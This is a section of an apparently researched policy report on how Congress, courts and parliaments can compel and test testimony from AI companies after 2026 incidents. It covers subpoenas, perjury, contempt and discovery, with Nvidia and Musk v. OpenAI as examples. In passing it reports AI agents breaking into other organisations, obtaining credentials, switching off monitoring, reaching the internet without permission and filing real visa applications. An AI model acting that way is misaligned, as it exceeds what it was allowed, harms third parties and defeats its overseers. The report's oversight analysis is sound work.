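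### From a letter to a sworn hearing

Committees usually start with a polite request and become more forceful if the company resists. In November, for example, three House committee chairs asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang for a briefing and threatened him with a subpoena eight days later, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026).

| Form of questioning | Can the company refuse? | Under oath? | In public? | Is a deliberate lie a crime? |
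|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from individual members | Yes | No | Only if someone publishes it | Probably not |
| Letter from a committee chair | Yes | No | Only if someone publishes it | Yes, if it is part of a committee investigation |
| Briefing for a committee | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it is part of a committee investigation |
| Transcribed interview | Yes | Usually not | No, but the committee may release the transcript | Yes |
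| Deposition | Not if there is a subpoena | Yes | No, but the committee may release the transcript | Yes |
| Sworn hearing | Not if there is a subpoena | Yes | Usually | Yes |

The House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in July (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*). A briefing is a quick way to learn the basic facts but a poor way to test them, because the company largely decides what to present and there may be no transcript.

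In a transcribed interview or a deposition, committee lawyers can question one person for hours and follow up on vague answers. In a public hearing, each member usually has five minutes, and the witness can use up much of that time. House rules allow longer rounds and questioning by staff, but committees seldom use either. An engineer who watched the agents in June would probably reveal more in a deposition than Altman would in a hearing, though the public might have to wait months for the transcript.

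### What a subpoena adds and what an oath adds

Without a subpoena, an executive can decline to appear, or can agree to testify under oath and still decline to answer a question. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, turned down an invitation to testify in 2025, according to Office of Sen. Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). A subpoena would have required him to appear.

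A subpoena can also demand documents, which may be more useful than testimony. Messages between OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June could show who advised against stopping the test run, even if nobody remembered it a year later.

The oath makes less legal difference than calls for sworn testimony suggest, because the law against unsworn false statements to federal agencies also covers many lies to Congress. In November 2005 the chairman of a Senate hearing refused to put oil executives under oath. Several of them then denied that their companies had taken part in Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. A White House document that emerged soon afterward showed that some of the companies had met with the task force. The executives could not have committed perjury because they were not under oath. Senators pointed out that the law on unsworn statements still applied, but nobody was prosecuted.

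Perjury can be harder to prove than an unsworn false statement. Under the main perjury statute, one witness's uncorroborated word is not enough to convict. The law on unsworn false statements has no such rule, and prosecutors can also use it for sworn testimony. The oath may still make a witness more careful, particularly on live television.

### Whether a false answer to a letter is a crime

The law on unsworn statements, section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, covers lies to Congress only in administrative business, such as claims for payment, or in an "investigation or review" carried out under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress.

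Casar and his colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic as individual members. No committee had authorised their inquiry, so even a deliberate lie in reply would probably not have broken section 1001. A prosecutor could argue that a member's own office is an "office of the Congress", but on that reading the statute would cover almost any letter from a member, and its reference to committees would be largely pointless.

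Josh Hawley's letter to OpenAI in September was different because he was opening an investigation as chair of a Senate subcommittee. A false answer to him would probably have been a crime, though a company could have legally ignored either letter.

False written answers to a committee can lead to prosecution. In 2018 Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen pleaded guilty to lying in a written statement to two congressional committees about a proposed tower in Moscow.

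Section 1001 also prohibits concealing important facts, but courts generally require that the person had a legal duty to disclose them. A company has no legal duty to answer a letter from Congress, so it commits no crime if it skips the hardest questions and answers the rest truthfully.

### How rarely prosecutors charge people with lying to Congress

In 2007, the lawyer P.J. Meitl found only six people who had been convicted of perjury or related offences before Congress since the 1940s. A few others have been convicted since, including Cohen and, by a jury in 2019, Trump's adviser Roger Stone.

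A vague question makes it difficult to prove that a witness knowingly lied. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The Justice Department investigated them for perjury but never charged them, partly because they had testified only about what they believed. An AI executive who said "I believe our safeguards were adequate" would be just as hard to prosecute.

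Congress also has no prosecutors of its own. The Justice Department decides whether to bring charges, and the president can pardon anyone who is convicted, as Trump pardoned Stone. Executives on good terms with the White House may not worry much about prosecution before Trump leaves office in January 2029.

An executive who lied to Congress could still face charges under the next president. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for perjury or false statements. If an executive lied to a committee in February 2027, prosecutors could bring charges until February 2032, three years into the next presidency. Only a pardon would remove that risk, and an executive can't count on getting one.

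### Contempt and how Congress enforces it

A witness who defies a subpoena can be held in contempt of Congress, a misdemeanour with a sentence of one to 12 months in jail. The committee votes first, then the whole House or Senate, and the matter goes to the US attorney in Washington. The prosecutor has a statutory "duty" to take the case to a grand jury, but the Justice Department has often declined to do so, particularly when the witness was a government official following the president's instructions.

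Criminal contempt punishes a witness for refusing to testify but does not necessarily produce the testimony. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, former Trump advisers, each served four months in prison in 2024 for defying the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. By then the committee had shut down without hearing from either.

The Senate has a better option against companies, because a statute lets it ask a federal court to order a private party to comply with a subpoena. Anyone who disobeys the order can face mounting penalties. The Senate used this power against Backpage, a classified advertising site it was investigating over sex trafficking. A subcommittee issued the subpoena in October 2015, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court. In August a judge ordered the site's chief executive to hand over the documents, and in September the Supreme Court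 declined to intervene. The House has no equivalent statute, but it can also vote to go to court.

On the same timetable, a committee that subpoenaed an AI developer in February 2027 would get the documents in about January 2028. That would be soon enough to help write a law but far too late to stop a dangerous test. Most companies don't fight for that long, because refusing attracts attention and irritates the people who write their regulations.

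Congress can also arrest and detain witnesses itself. It last did so in the 1930s, and few people expect it to detain the head of an AI company.

### What a witness can refuse to reveal

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them. It does not protect corporations, and an employee can't use it to withhold company records. OpenAI's security staff could therefore decline to explain what they did in June, but the company would still have to hand over their emails.

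A committee can compel witnesses who invoke the Fifth Amendment to testify by giving them immunity. This requires a two-thirds vote of the committee and a court order, and prosecutors then can't use the testimony, or anything they learn from it, against that witness. An appeals court overturned Oliver North's convictions in the Iran–Contra affair because his immunised testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Immunity therefore makes more sense for a junior engineer than for an executive who might deserve prosecution.

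Attorney-client privilege is a less certain protection. In court, a company can usually withhold what its employees told its lawyers during an internal investigation. Congressional committees say they aren't bound by the privilege, though they often respect it, and the courts have never fully settled the question. Companies often have lawyers investigate accidents, so some of the best evidence about the July intrusion may be in documents that OpenAI would claim were privileged.

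Trade secrets are not exempt either, but committees can agree to limit who sees them. In 2025 Hawley's office invited companies to discuss a confidentiality agreement for documents about chatbots. Committees can take classified evidence in closed session, and can vote to close a hearing if testimony would reveal other sensitive security information, such as an unpatched software flaw.

A subpoena can also help a witness who wants to talk. Many technology employees have signed confidentiality agreements, but a private contract does not excuse anyone from testifying to Congress. Employees who fear their employer will sue sometimes ask a committee for a "friendly" subpoena so that they can say they had no choice.

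### The answers Casar received

Casar and his colleagues wrote to the companies on the same day they wrote to Johnson. The letter to OpenAI had 29 signatories and contained 23 questions, a demand that the company publish its logs, and a deadline of 24 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026)). Twenty-two members signed a similar letter to Anthropic.

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline and OpenAI a week late, on 31 August. Rep. Greg Casar called both replies "insufficient" on 2 September and said neither company had released its logs, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

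OpenAI had referred Casar to material it had already made public and to the studies by METR and Redwood Research. Casar objected that the outside researchers had only six days of supervised access and could not examine anything after 13 July. His best complaint, in Casar (2026), was that OpenAI had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. In a footnote to its reply, OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities" in May and June but did not describe or count them.

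Casar (2026) told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that his company had also failed to fully answer most of the questions. In particular, it had not said how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits. The companies should be able to check facts like this, but neither reply gave the figure.

Some of Casar's other criticisms were less fair. He complained that neither company had committed to safeguards that would guarantee the incident could not happen again, which no careful company could promise. He also wanted the logs made public, which could have exposed Hugging Face's data or taught other people how to carry out the attack. A committee could have offered to receive the logs in confidence, but Casar and his colleagues were writing as individuals and had no committee procedure for keeping them secret.

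Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full, but this deadline, like the first, was not binding. Even so, the letters put both companies on record, and a committee can now start with the questions the companies avoided.

### Hawley's inquiry

Hawley's subcommittee oversees disaster management. On 9 September he wrote to Altman with 16 questions and a demand for documents, all due by 1 October. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its August report.

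Hawley wanted OpenAI's internal communications and the reasons for its leadership's decisions, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). He also asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" An OpenAI spokesperson publicly responded that the company had already conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report.

That report may have made Hawley's job easier. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* argues that the useful questions are now narrower, such as who authorised the restart of testing in July and whom the internal team told about the agents' behaviour in May. A company can't answer these by pointing to a general account of what happened. But Hawley's letter, like Casar's, only requested answers.

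Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI on 30 September, the day before the deadline. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified, and Hawley argued that developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Neither Hawley nor OpenAI appears to have published answers to the 16 questions by early December, and there appear to be no reports of a subpoena to the company.

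Hawley was better placed than Casar to compel testimony because his party controlled the Senate and he chaired a subcommittee. But Krishnan notes that Hawley's position on liability put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. That would have made it harder for him to win Republican votes for a subpoena or a contempt resolution.

### What changes on 3 January 2027

When Democrats take control of both chambers, a House committee chair could resend Casar's 23 questions to OpenAI unchanged. Lying deliberately in response would then probably be a crime, and the chair could subpoena the company if its answers were incomplete. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, one of several that could take up the inquiry. Ramirez, the senior Democrat on the House cybersecurity subcommittee, is seeking to chair the Homeland Security Committee's oversight subcommittee, according to Hendrix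 and Jackson.

In the Senate, Hawley will lose his chairmanship. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is set to chair the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which pursued Backpage. In September he wrote to OpenAI about limits on the outside audit of the incident (Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026)).

Blumenthal has already shown how he might use the position. On 5 November he told companies that had donated to Trump's White House ballroom to hand over documents voluntarily or face possible subpoenas in January. Shepardson reports in *Democratic senator demands tech firms, FCC chair turn over documents* that major companies had ignored such requests or provided no documents over the previous two years. Companies will find it harder to withhold documents from someone who can subpoena them.

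AI accidents will have to compete for attention with the ballroom inquiry and other investigations. Democrats have promised to investigate Nvidia's chip exports, government surveillance contracts and many other matters, and committees have a limited number of lawyers. Lawmakers have not decided whether to create a new Senate committee for AI, according to the Associated Press. Without one, several committees could call the same executives and ask them the same questions.

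After the change, Democrats can hold an executive in contempt, but Trump's appointees will still control the Justice Department and decide whether to prosecute. The Senate's power to go to court will be more useful against a company determined to resist. House subpoenas also lapse at the end of each Congress, so a company that delays until January 2029 might escape one altogether.

### Theatre, leaks and political revenge

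In many congressional hearings, members make speeches, executives give rehearsed answers, and neither side learns much, mostly because of poor preparation. Before a House subcommittee questioned the heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google about their market power in 2020, it spent a year collecting documents. Members could therefore confront Mark Zuckerberg with his own emails about buying Instagram. A committee investigating OpenAI could similarly get the logs and internal messages first, then depose staff, and call Sam Altman last.

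Leaks are a more serious worry. A company's documents might reveal how it trains its models or where its security is weak, and dozens of members and staff could see them. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, so a company whose secrets came out in a hearing would have little recourse. Committees can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material at the company's offices or leaving out technical details they don't need, such as the model's weights when they are trying to find out who let the June test continue.

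The new majority could also use its subpoenas to punish political opponents. Several of the executives it might call supported Trump, and Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars backing Republicans in the midterms, according to The Korea Times. Markey promised forests of subpoenas as soon as the results were in, which makes an inquiry look more like revenge. An executive who could present it that way would find it easier to refuse to testify, and the Justice Department would find it easier not to prosecute.

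Members of both parties have raised concerns about the July intrusion. Hawley's inquiry covered much the same ground as Casar's, and the House cybersecurity subcommittee's request for a briefing was bipartisan. New committee chairs could build on this by asking Republicans to co-sign subpoenas and by releasing full transcripts instead of selected excerpts. They could also start with OpenAI and Anthropic before turning to Musk, since both companies have already admitted that their models broke into other people's systems, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance the main pro-AI political fund.

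## What sworn and public questioning has revealed so far

By early December 2026, no head of a frontier developer appears to have testified under oath about that year's break-ins. But OpenAI's Sam Altman had given sworn evidence on other matters in a lawsuit, and Congress had spent three days questioning the chief executive and the top lawyer of Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models. Altman's evidence, the Nvidia questioning and two older hearings give some idea of what a sworn inquiry into the break-ins could reveal.

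| Questioning | Who asked | Why the witnesses came | Under oath? | Company documents the questioners had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco executives, House, April 1994 | Subcommittee members | Invitation | Yes | Few |
| Former AI laboratory staff, Senate, September 2024 | Subcommittee members | They wanted to | Yes | Apparently none |
| *Musk v. OpenAI*, April–May 2026 | Lawyers for each side | Lawsuit | Yes | Memos, messages and financial records |
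| Nvidia, House, 1–2 December 2026 | Four committee leaders | Threat of a subpoena | Chief executive yes; lawyer unclear | Apparently few |
| Nvidia, Senate, 3 December 2026 | Banking Committee members | Agreed to appear | Yes | Apparently few |

### Discovery and depositions

In a US federal lawsuit, discovery usually starts with documents. Each side lists the records it wants, such as emails, text messages and board papers. The other side must hand over any relevant to a claim or defence, unless they are privileged or the search would cost too much relative to what is at stake. Each side can also send written questions that the other must answer under oath. If a company withholds something, a judge can order it to comply and penalise it if it still refuses.

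A deposition is sworn questioning outside the courtroom, often on video. Federal rules normally allow each side ten depositions of up to seven hours each. The witness's lawyer can object to a question, but the witness generally has to answer it anyway. The questioner has usually read the witness's emails, so lying or claiming not to remember is riskier than with a questioner who has read only press reports.

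A party can also depose a company as a whole by listing the topics it wants to ask about. The company must then choose someone to speak for it and brief that person on what it knows. In a suit over the Hugging Face intrusion, a claimant could list the decision to let the June test run continue. OpenAI would then have to prepare a witness to explain that decision, and could not send an executive who knew nothing about it.

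Most of this material stays private. Judges routinely let companies mark business records as confidential, and the public usually sees them only if someone files them in court or uses them at trial. Most cases settle before that, as *Garcia v. Character Technologies* did. *Musk v. OpenAI* was unusual because the claimant was the world's richest man, owned a competing AI company and was willing to take the case to a public trial.

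### The evidence in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and contributed $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft, claiming they had betrayed its charitable mission. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. OpenAI risked having to pay about $150 billion and remove its leaders, according to The Standard.

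Musk's lawyers told the jury that OpenAI could not win if jurors did not believe Altman, and much of their evidence was about his honesty. Some of it came from a memo that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote for Altman alone in September 2022. She complained of "constant panic" and described the company's approach as "do-everything and do it fast". Jurors also watched a video of her deposition, in which a lawyer asked whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had thought Altman was honest. She paused for a long time and answered, "Not always."

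Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who sat on the board that fired Altman in November 2023, testified in person. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, report that he confirmed writing a memo to the board that year accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He also said he later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, to try to save the company. Another former director, Helen Toner, testified by video that the board acted because of a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight.

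The board said in 2023 that Altman was "not consistently candid" with it, but gave few details. Discovery and the trial added names, dates and documents. Some of this came out before the trial, when Sutskever's deposition became public in 2025.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed in court that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That is about 3.5% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. The figure mattered to Musk's claim that Brockman had unjustly enriched himself. It is also relevant to understanding OpenAI's safety decisions, since a delay that lowered the company's value by a tenth would cost him about $3 billion.

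On cross-examination, Musk's lawyer confronted Altman with comments from eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to people. Altman disagreed and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The lawyers also asked about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he had a financial stake. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* names the payments company Stripe, the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Documents showed that his investments in companies that worked with OpenAI were worth billions of dollars. Altman said he had generally recused himself when there might be a conflict, and OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts.

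Altman had answered a question about his finances under oath before, at a hearing in May 2023. When a senator asked whether he made a lot of money, he replied that he had no equity in OpenAI. The senator did not ask about his stakes in OpenAI's business partners, but Musk's lawyers later did because discovery had given them the records.

Some witnesses against Altman had reasons to be hostile. Musk runs a competitor, and Murati and Sutskever have founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI. Another OpenAI official, Joshua Achiam, testified that Altman had always been honest with him. The two memos are harder to discount than the testimony, because Murati and Sutskever wrote them before Musk sued and while they still worked at OpenAI.

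### A verdict about the deadline

On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Legal deadlines for bringing claims often run from when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims.

The jury therefore did not need to decide whether Altman had lied or whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a nonprofit. Its verdict does not clear Altman or establish that the testimony was true. But the trial record remains public. James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer quoted in a Reuters report carried by The Standard, said OpenAI had been left with "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" permanently public.

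Other claimants can now read that evidence without paying for the discovery that produced it. They could probably use Altman's testimony against OpenAI in court, because American evidence rules generally let a party quote what its opponent's executives have said about their work. Murati's or Sutskever's testimony would be harder to use if that witness was available to testify again.

### What the trial showed about governance and about safety

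The testimony that attracted the most attention was about who controlled OpenAI, who profited from it, and whether its directors could trust its chief executive. The public learned little from it about technical safety, such as how OpenAI tested its models, what the tests found, or whether the company could contain a model that misbehaved.

One reason is that discovery covers only what is relevant to the claims. Musk alleged a broken promise to run a charity, so emails about money and control were plainly relevant and test logs mostly were not. Another reason is that the verdict came shortly before OpenAI staff first noticed, in late May, that an agent was using an improvised message board, so nobody could have asked about that at the trial.

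The evidence about governance has some bearing on safety. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to be able to stop the company from doing something dangerous, and it could not do that reliably if its chief executive misled it. Murati's complaint about speed also resembles the allegation in *Raine v. OpenAI* that Altman cut short the testing of a model. But she wrote the memo before ChatGPT existed, and the Raines' claim concerns a launch in 2024. The Raines would need messages from the weeks before that launch, which discovery in their own case could produce.

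### How Congress got Nvidia's executives to appear

Nvidia is a chipmaker and not a frontier developer for the purposes of this report, but its case is the closest recent test of how Congress questions an AI executive. Lawmakers wanted to know how Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China despite US export controls. They focused particularly on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips into China, and the company denies doing so.

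Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, turned down a June request from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Asked To Brief Congress*. In November, three Republican House chairmen asked to interview him and the company's general counsel, Tim Teter. IANS's *US* (2026) reports that the chairmen threatened to subpoena the two men if they did not agree by the evening of 13 November. Both then agreed, so the committees issued no subpoenas. Warren could not make such a threat because she was in the minority.

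It is slightly unclear whether the House sessions were sworn. The chairmen asked for transcribed interviews, which usually involve no oath, and Nvidia used the same term afterwards. But WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reported that Huang answered under oath. Two of his questioners said the same: Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, quoted in Republic World's *Nvidia Claims 'Open Engagement' with US Congress After Huang's Testimony*, and Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat. It is less clear whether Teter took an oath the next day. In the Senate, Warren repeatedly reminded Huang that he was under oath, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

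### What Huang could not remember

The House session on 1 December lasted nearly 12 hours. By the committees' count, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, or about one such answer every three minutes. Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, said they had "serious concerns about his inability to recall basic facts" (Los Angeles Times, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026).

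Saying "I do not recall" 138 times does not by itself prove that Huang was evasive. A chief executive may truthfully not know how many chips one customer bought, lawyers advise witnesses not to guess, and questioners can inflate the total by asking the same thing in several ways. But Huang also gave that answer to some questions about his own actions. WKNO's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that he said he routinely deleted his messages but could not recall whether he had deleted those with President Trump.

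The committees seem to have begun with few of Nvidia's internal records, so they had little to refresh Huang's memory with. They did receive a memo that the White House had given him about his testimony. At the Senate hearing two days later, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve its documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

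### What Nvidia's general counsel said

Teter answered questions from the same four lawmakers on 2 December. Mast said they had asked him almost all the same questions and that he "knew all of the answers", according to CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*. When a reporter asked whether Teter had contradicted Huang, Moolenaar answered "Yes."

One contradiction was about who was in charge of Nvidia's compliance with the export rules. Huang had said it was Teter, but Teter said it wasn't, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang's testimony in widening inquiry*. Meeks concluded that nobody was really in charge. This may be the most useful thing the House learned, and it came from asking two people the same question on consecutive days.

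Huang also said that Megaspeed had done nothing wrong as far as he knew, but Teter had put it on an internal list of customers Nvidia would not sell to. Huang told the House that he had learned of the decision only afterwards and did not know the reason.

These accounts of Teter's testimony come mostly from lawmakers, and they don't entirely agree. Moolenaar also said Teter had been "unable to give straight answers" about compliance (The Straits Times, *US lawmakers say Nvidia's top lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang*). Nvidia said Teter had answered the committee's specific questions and that his evidence built on Huang's.

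Descriptions of Huang's session were unreliable too. Meeks said in a statement that Huang had "admitted under oath" that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers*. But WXXI News reported that Meeks said Huang had not specifically said this about Nvidia's chips. The transcript, which the committees released on 4 December, supports the more cautious version. In the passage the Los Angeles Times quotes, Huang said only that he had seen reports and understood that Nvidia's staff investigated them.

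### What the public hearing added

Huang said in the Senate on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. A year earlier he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion. Reporters had written about the smuggling long before the hearing, so the main news was Huang's acknowledgement of it.

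He also explained the ban on Megaspeed, some details of which he had learned only that week. He said Nvidia employees had visited one of Megaspeed's data centres, and some of its staff had not wanted them to examine the systems. He had earlier told the House that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed produced no evidence of smuggling. Both statements may be true, but finding no evidence means much less if the employees could not inspect the systems properly. The House and the public could not see this until he had answered both questions.

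Other answers were less helpful. Warren asked Huang whether he stood by his earlier claim that Nvidia had vetted Megaspeed. Mother Jones describes this as a simple yes-or-no question, but Huang replied, "I made statements that were truthful." A questioner with Nvidia's inspection reports could have asked which visit he meant and what the inspectors had written.

After three days, lawmakers still did not know how the chips had reached China or what Nvidia's staff knew when Huang denied that chips were going there. The Justice Department may know more. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that the department has sent Nvidia subpoenas, some of them months old, and that investigators do not regard the company as a target.

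Securities law led to a different disclosure shortly before the House released the transcript, when Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission that an internal investigation had found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting. Frontier developers that sell shares to the public owe investors similar duties.

In an inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion, Altman could say, perhaps truthfully, that he did not know who had advised against stopping the June test. Congress cannot use the court rule that requires a company to prepare a witness, but before choosing whom to call, it could ask OpenAI to name the person responsible for each decision.

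### Australia's hearing on 6 October

OpenAI faced questions in Australia's parliament on 6 October 2026, 12 days after the prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach. Australian committees can put witnesses under oath but often don't. Instead, the chair warns them that giving false or misleading evidence may be a contempt of parliament. The maximum penalty is six months in prison for a person and a fine of A$25,000 for a company.

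Committees can also hear evidence in private, but unlike testimony from a closed court deposition, that evidence is almost useless to someone who wants to sue. Australian law even prevents a claimant from relying in court on what a witness told a committee in public, so someone seeking compensation for the Medicare breach would have to prove any admission again with their own documents or witnesses. American courts have no equally broad rule, and an executive's statements to Congress can become evidence against the company.

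If a committee recalled OpenAI, it could start with the government papers tabled in November, after the hearing. It could ask who read the security team's internal write-up of the breach and why the company then took about four weeks to send its warning.

### What former staff told the Senate in 2024

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from four people who had worked in or overseen AI companies. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, swore them in (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). All four came willingly, and two had direct knowledge of OpenAI.

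William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI researching how to keep AI systems under control. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told senators that for long periods OpenAI had security flaws that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and that the team responsible for controlling future systems no longer existed after its leaders struggled to get the resources they needed and resigned.

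The public learned more about technical safety from Saunders in a few minutes than from the reported highlights of Musk's three-week trial. As a former employee, he could describe OpenAI's access controls from experience. But in his statement he did not say when the flaws in them existed, how they worked or whether OpenAI had fixed them, and he supplied no company records. He had also left in February 2024, so he could not say what had changed since. OpenAI had already published the finding behind his warning that its newest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat.

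Toner also testified at this hearing, a year and a half before jurors in Oakland saw her on video. Her opening statement to the senators was mostly about how seriously AI companies take the goal of matching human intelligence, and which laws might help. Musk's lawyers instead asked her why the board had fired Altman, so her testimony to them was about his honesty.

Saunders attached a letter from current and former AI laboratory staff who said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns publicly. Witnesses who volunteer are therefore a biased sample, because they tend to be people who have already left, often over disagreements with the company. Blumenthal's subcommittee could then have demanded OpenAI's security records for the periods Saunders referred to and questioned the people who still ran its security.

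### The tobacco executives and the documents

The best-known example of sworn testimony from an industry's leaders comes from a hearing that Henry Waxman's House subcommittee held on 14 April 1994. Seven tobacco executives testified, one after another, that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The subcommittee learned little about nicotine from their answers.

Congress learned more by getting a scientist permission to talk. Victor DeNoble had studied nicotine at Philip Morris in the early 1980s and found that rats would press a lever to get it. The company had closed his laboratory, and a confidentiality agreement kept him from discussing the work. Members pressed Philip Morris at the hearing to release him from the agreement. It did, and he testified two weeks later.

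The documents were even more damaging. Within weeks of the hearing, newspapers reported on internal papers that a paralegal had copied from Brown & Williamson, another of the seven companies. Its chief executive had just told Congress that he did not believe nicotine was addictive, but its general counsel had written in a 1963 memo that it was, and that the company was in the business of selling an addictive drug.

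Minnesota sued the industry that August and used discovery to obtain tens of millions of pages. The companies tried to withhold about 39,000 documents as privileged but lost in court. A House committee that had also subpoenaed those documents put most of them online in April 1998. The companies settled with Minnesota the next month for more than $6 billion and agreed to keep the documents open to the public.

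The executives' denials had some value. Millions of people saw them on television, and the documents did more harm to the companies because their leaders had just sworn to the opposite. But it took four years of litigation to get most of the documents. The companies had kept some of them for decades, and AI agents' logs may not last as long.

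## What inquirers with limited technical knowledge can learn

An oath obliges witnesses to tell the truth about what they know and believe, but it can't reveal facts their company hasn't discovered. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The practice form had failed to load, so the model had found the real one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) dates the applications to May and August. If Anthropic had not yet found them when it replied to Casar on 24 August, it could honestly have sworn to a count of unauthorised actions that was too low.

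Many of the most important questions about the July break-ins are not technical, so members of Congress can learn a good deal even though few of them could read an agent's logs or judge whether a safeguard works.

### Four kinds of question

The August letter to OpenAI from Rep. Casar and 28 colleagues (Rep. Casar's office, 2026) contains four kinds of question, which differ in how much a lay questioner can learn by asking them.

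| Kind of question | Example from the letter | Can a lay person ask it? | Can they recognise an evasion? | Can they check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter of record | Who classified the models' capabilities, at what level and on what date? | Yes | Yes, if the reply lacks a name, level or date | Yes, against documents or a second witness |
| Count | How often in the past year did a model used inside the company exceed its authorised limits? | Yes, if they define what to count | Yes, if the reply lacks a number | Partly; someone has to search the logs again |
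| Technical judgement | Are the safeguards against misaligned models strong enough? | Yes | Sometimes, by comparing it with the company's earlier statements | Not without expert help |
| Something nobody yet knows | Why did the agents acquire the objective that led to the attack? | Yes | Rarely, because "we don't know" may be true | No |

About half of the 23 questions are mainly about matters of record. They cover when OpenAI learned of the intrusion, whether anyone had warned it, and whether it was monitoring the agents. The classification question refers to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A member who has never read the framework can still check whether the reply gives a level and a date.

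Counts are harder because the questioner has to say what to count. An attack by hundreds of agents on one company over three days could be one unauthorised action or many thousands. The letter dealt with this by listing examples, such as an agent obtaining credentials or switching off monitoring. A count also depends on how much the company searched. Anthropic's July review reported that its models had broken into three organisations and that it had searched 141,006 test runs. A lay questioner can ask for both figures and for the number of runs the company has not searched.

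Casar's follow-up letter of 2 September (Rep. Casar's office, 2026) lists nine matters that OpenAI had left unanswered. Seven are records or counts, including the models' classification, whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident, and what happened to the data the agents took. The company could have answered most of these without resolving any scientific dispute, and it was easy to see that it had not.

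Inquirers can most easily challenge a technical judgement by citing the company's own words. Anthropic had classified its incidents as operational failures partly because the models' written reasoning showed that they believed the internet was simulated. In their letter to Anthropic, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), the members cited the company's own research, which found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked what other tests Anthropic had run on the incidents. A member doesn't need to understand those tests to notice that a reply names none. But if Anthropic named three and said they all confirmed its view, a lay questioner would need an expert's help to challenge that answer.

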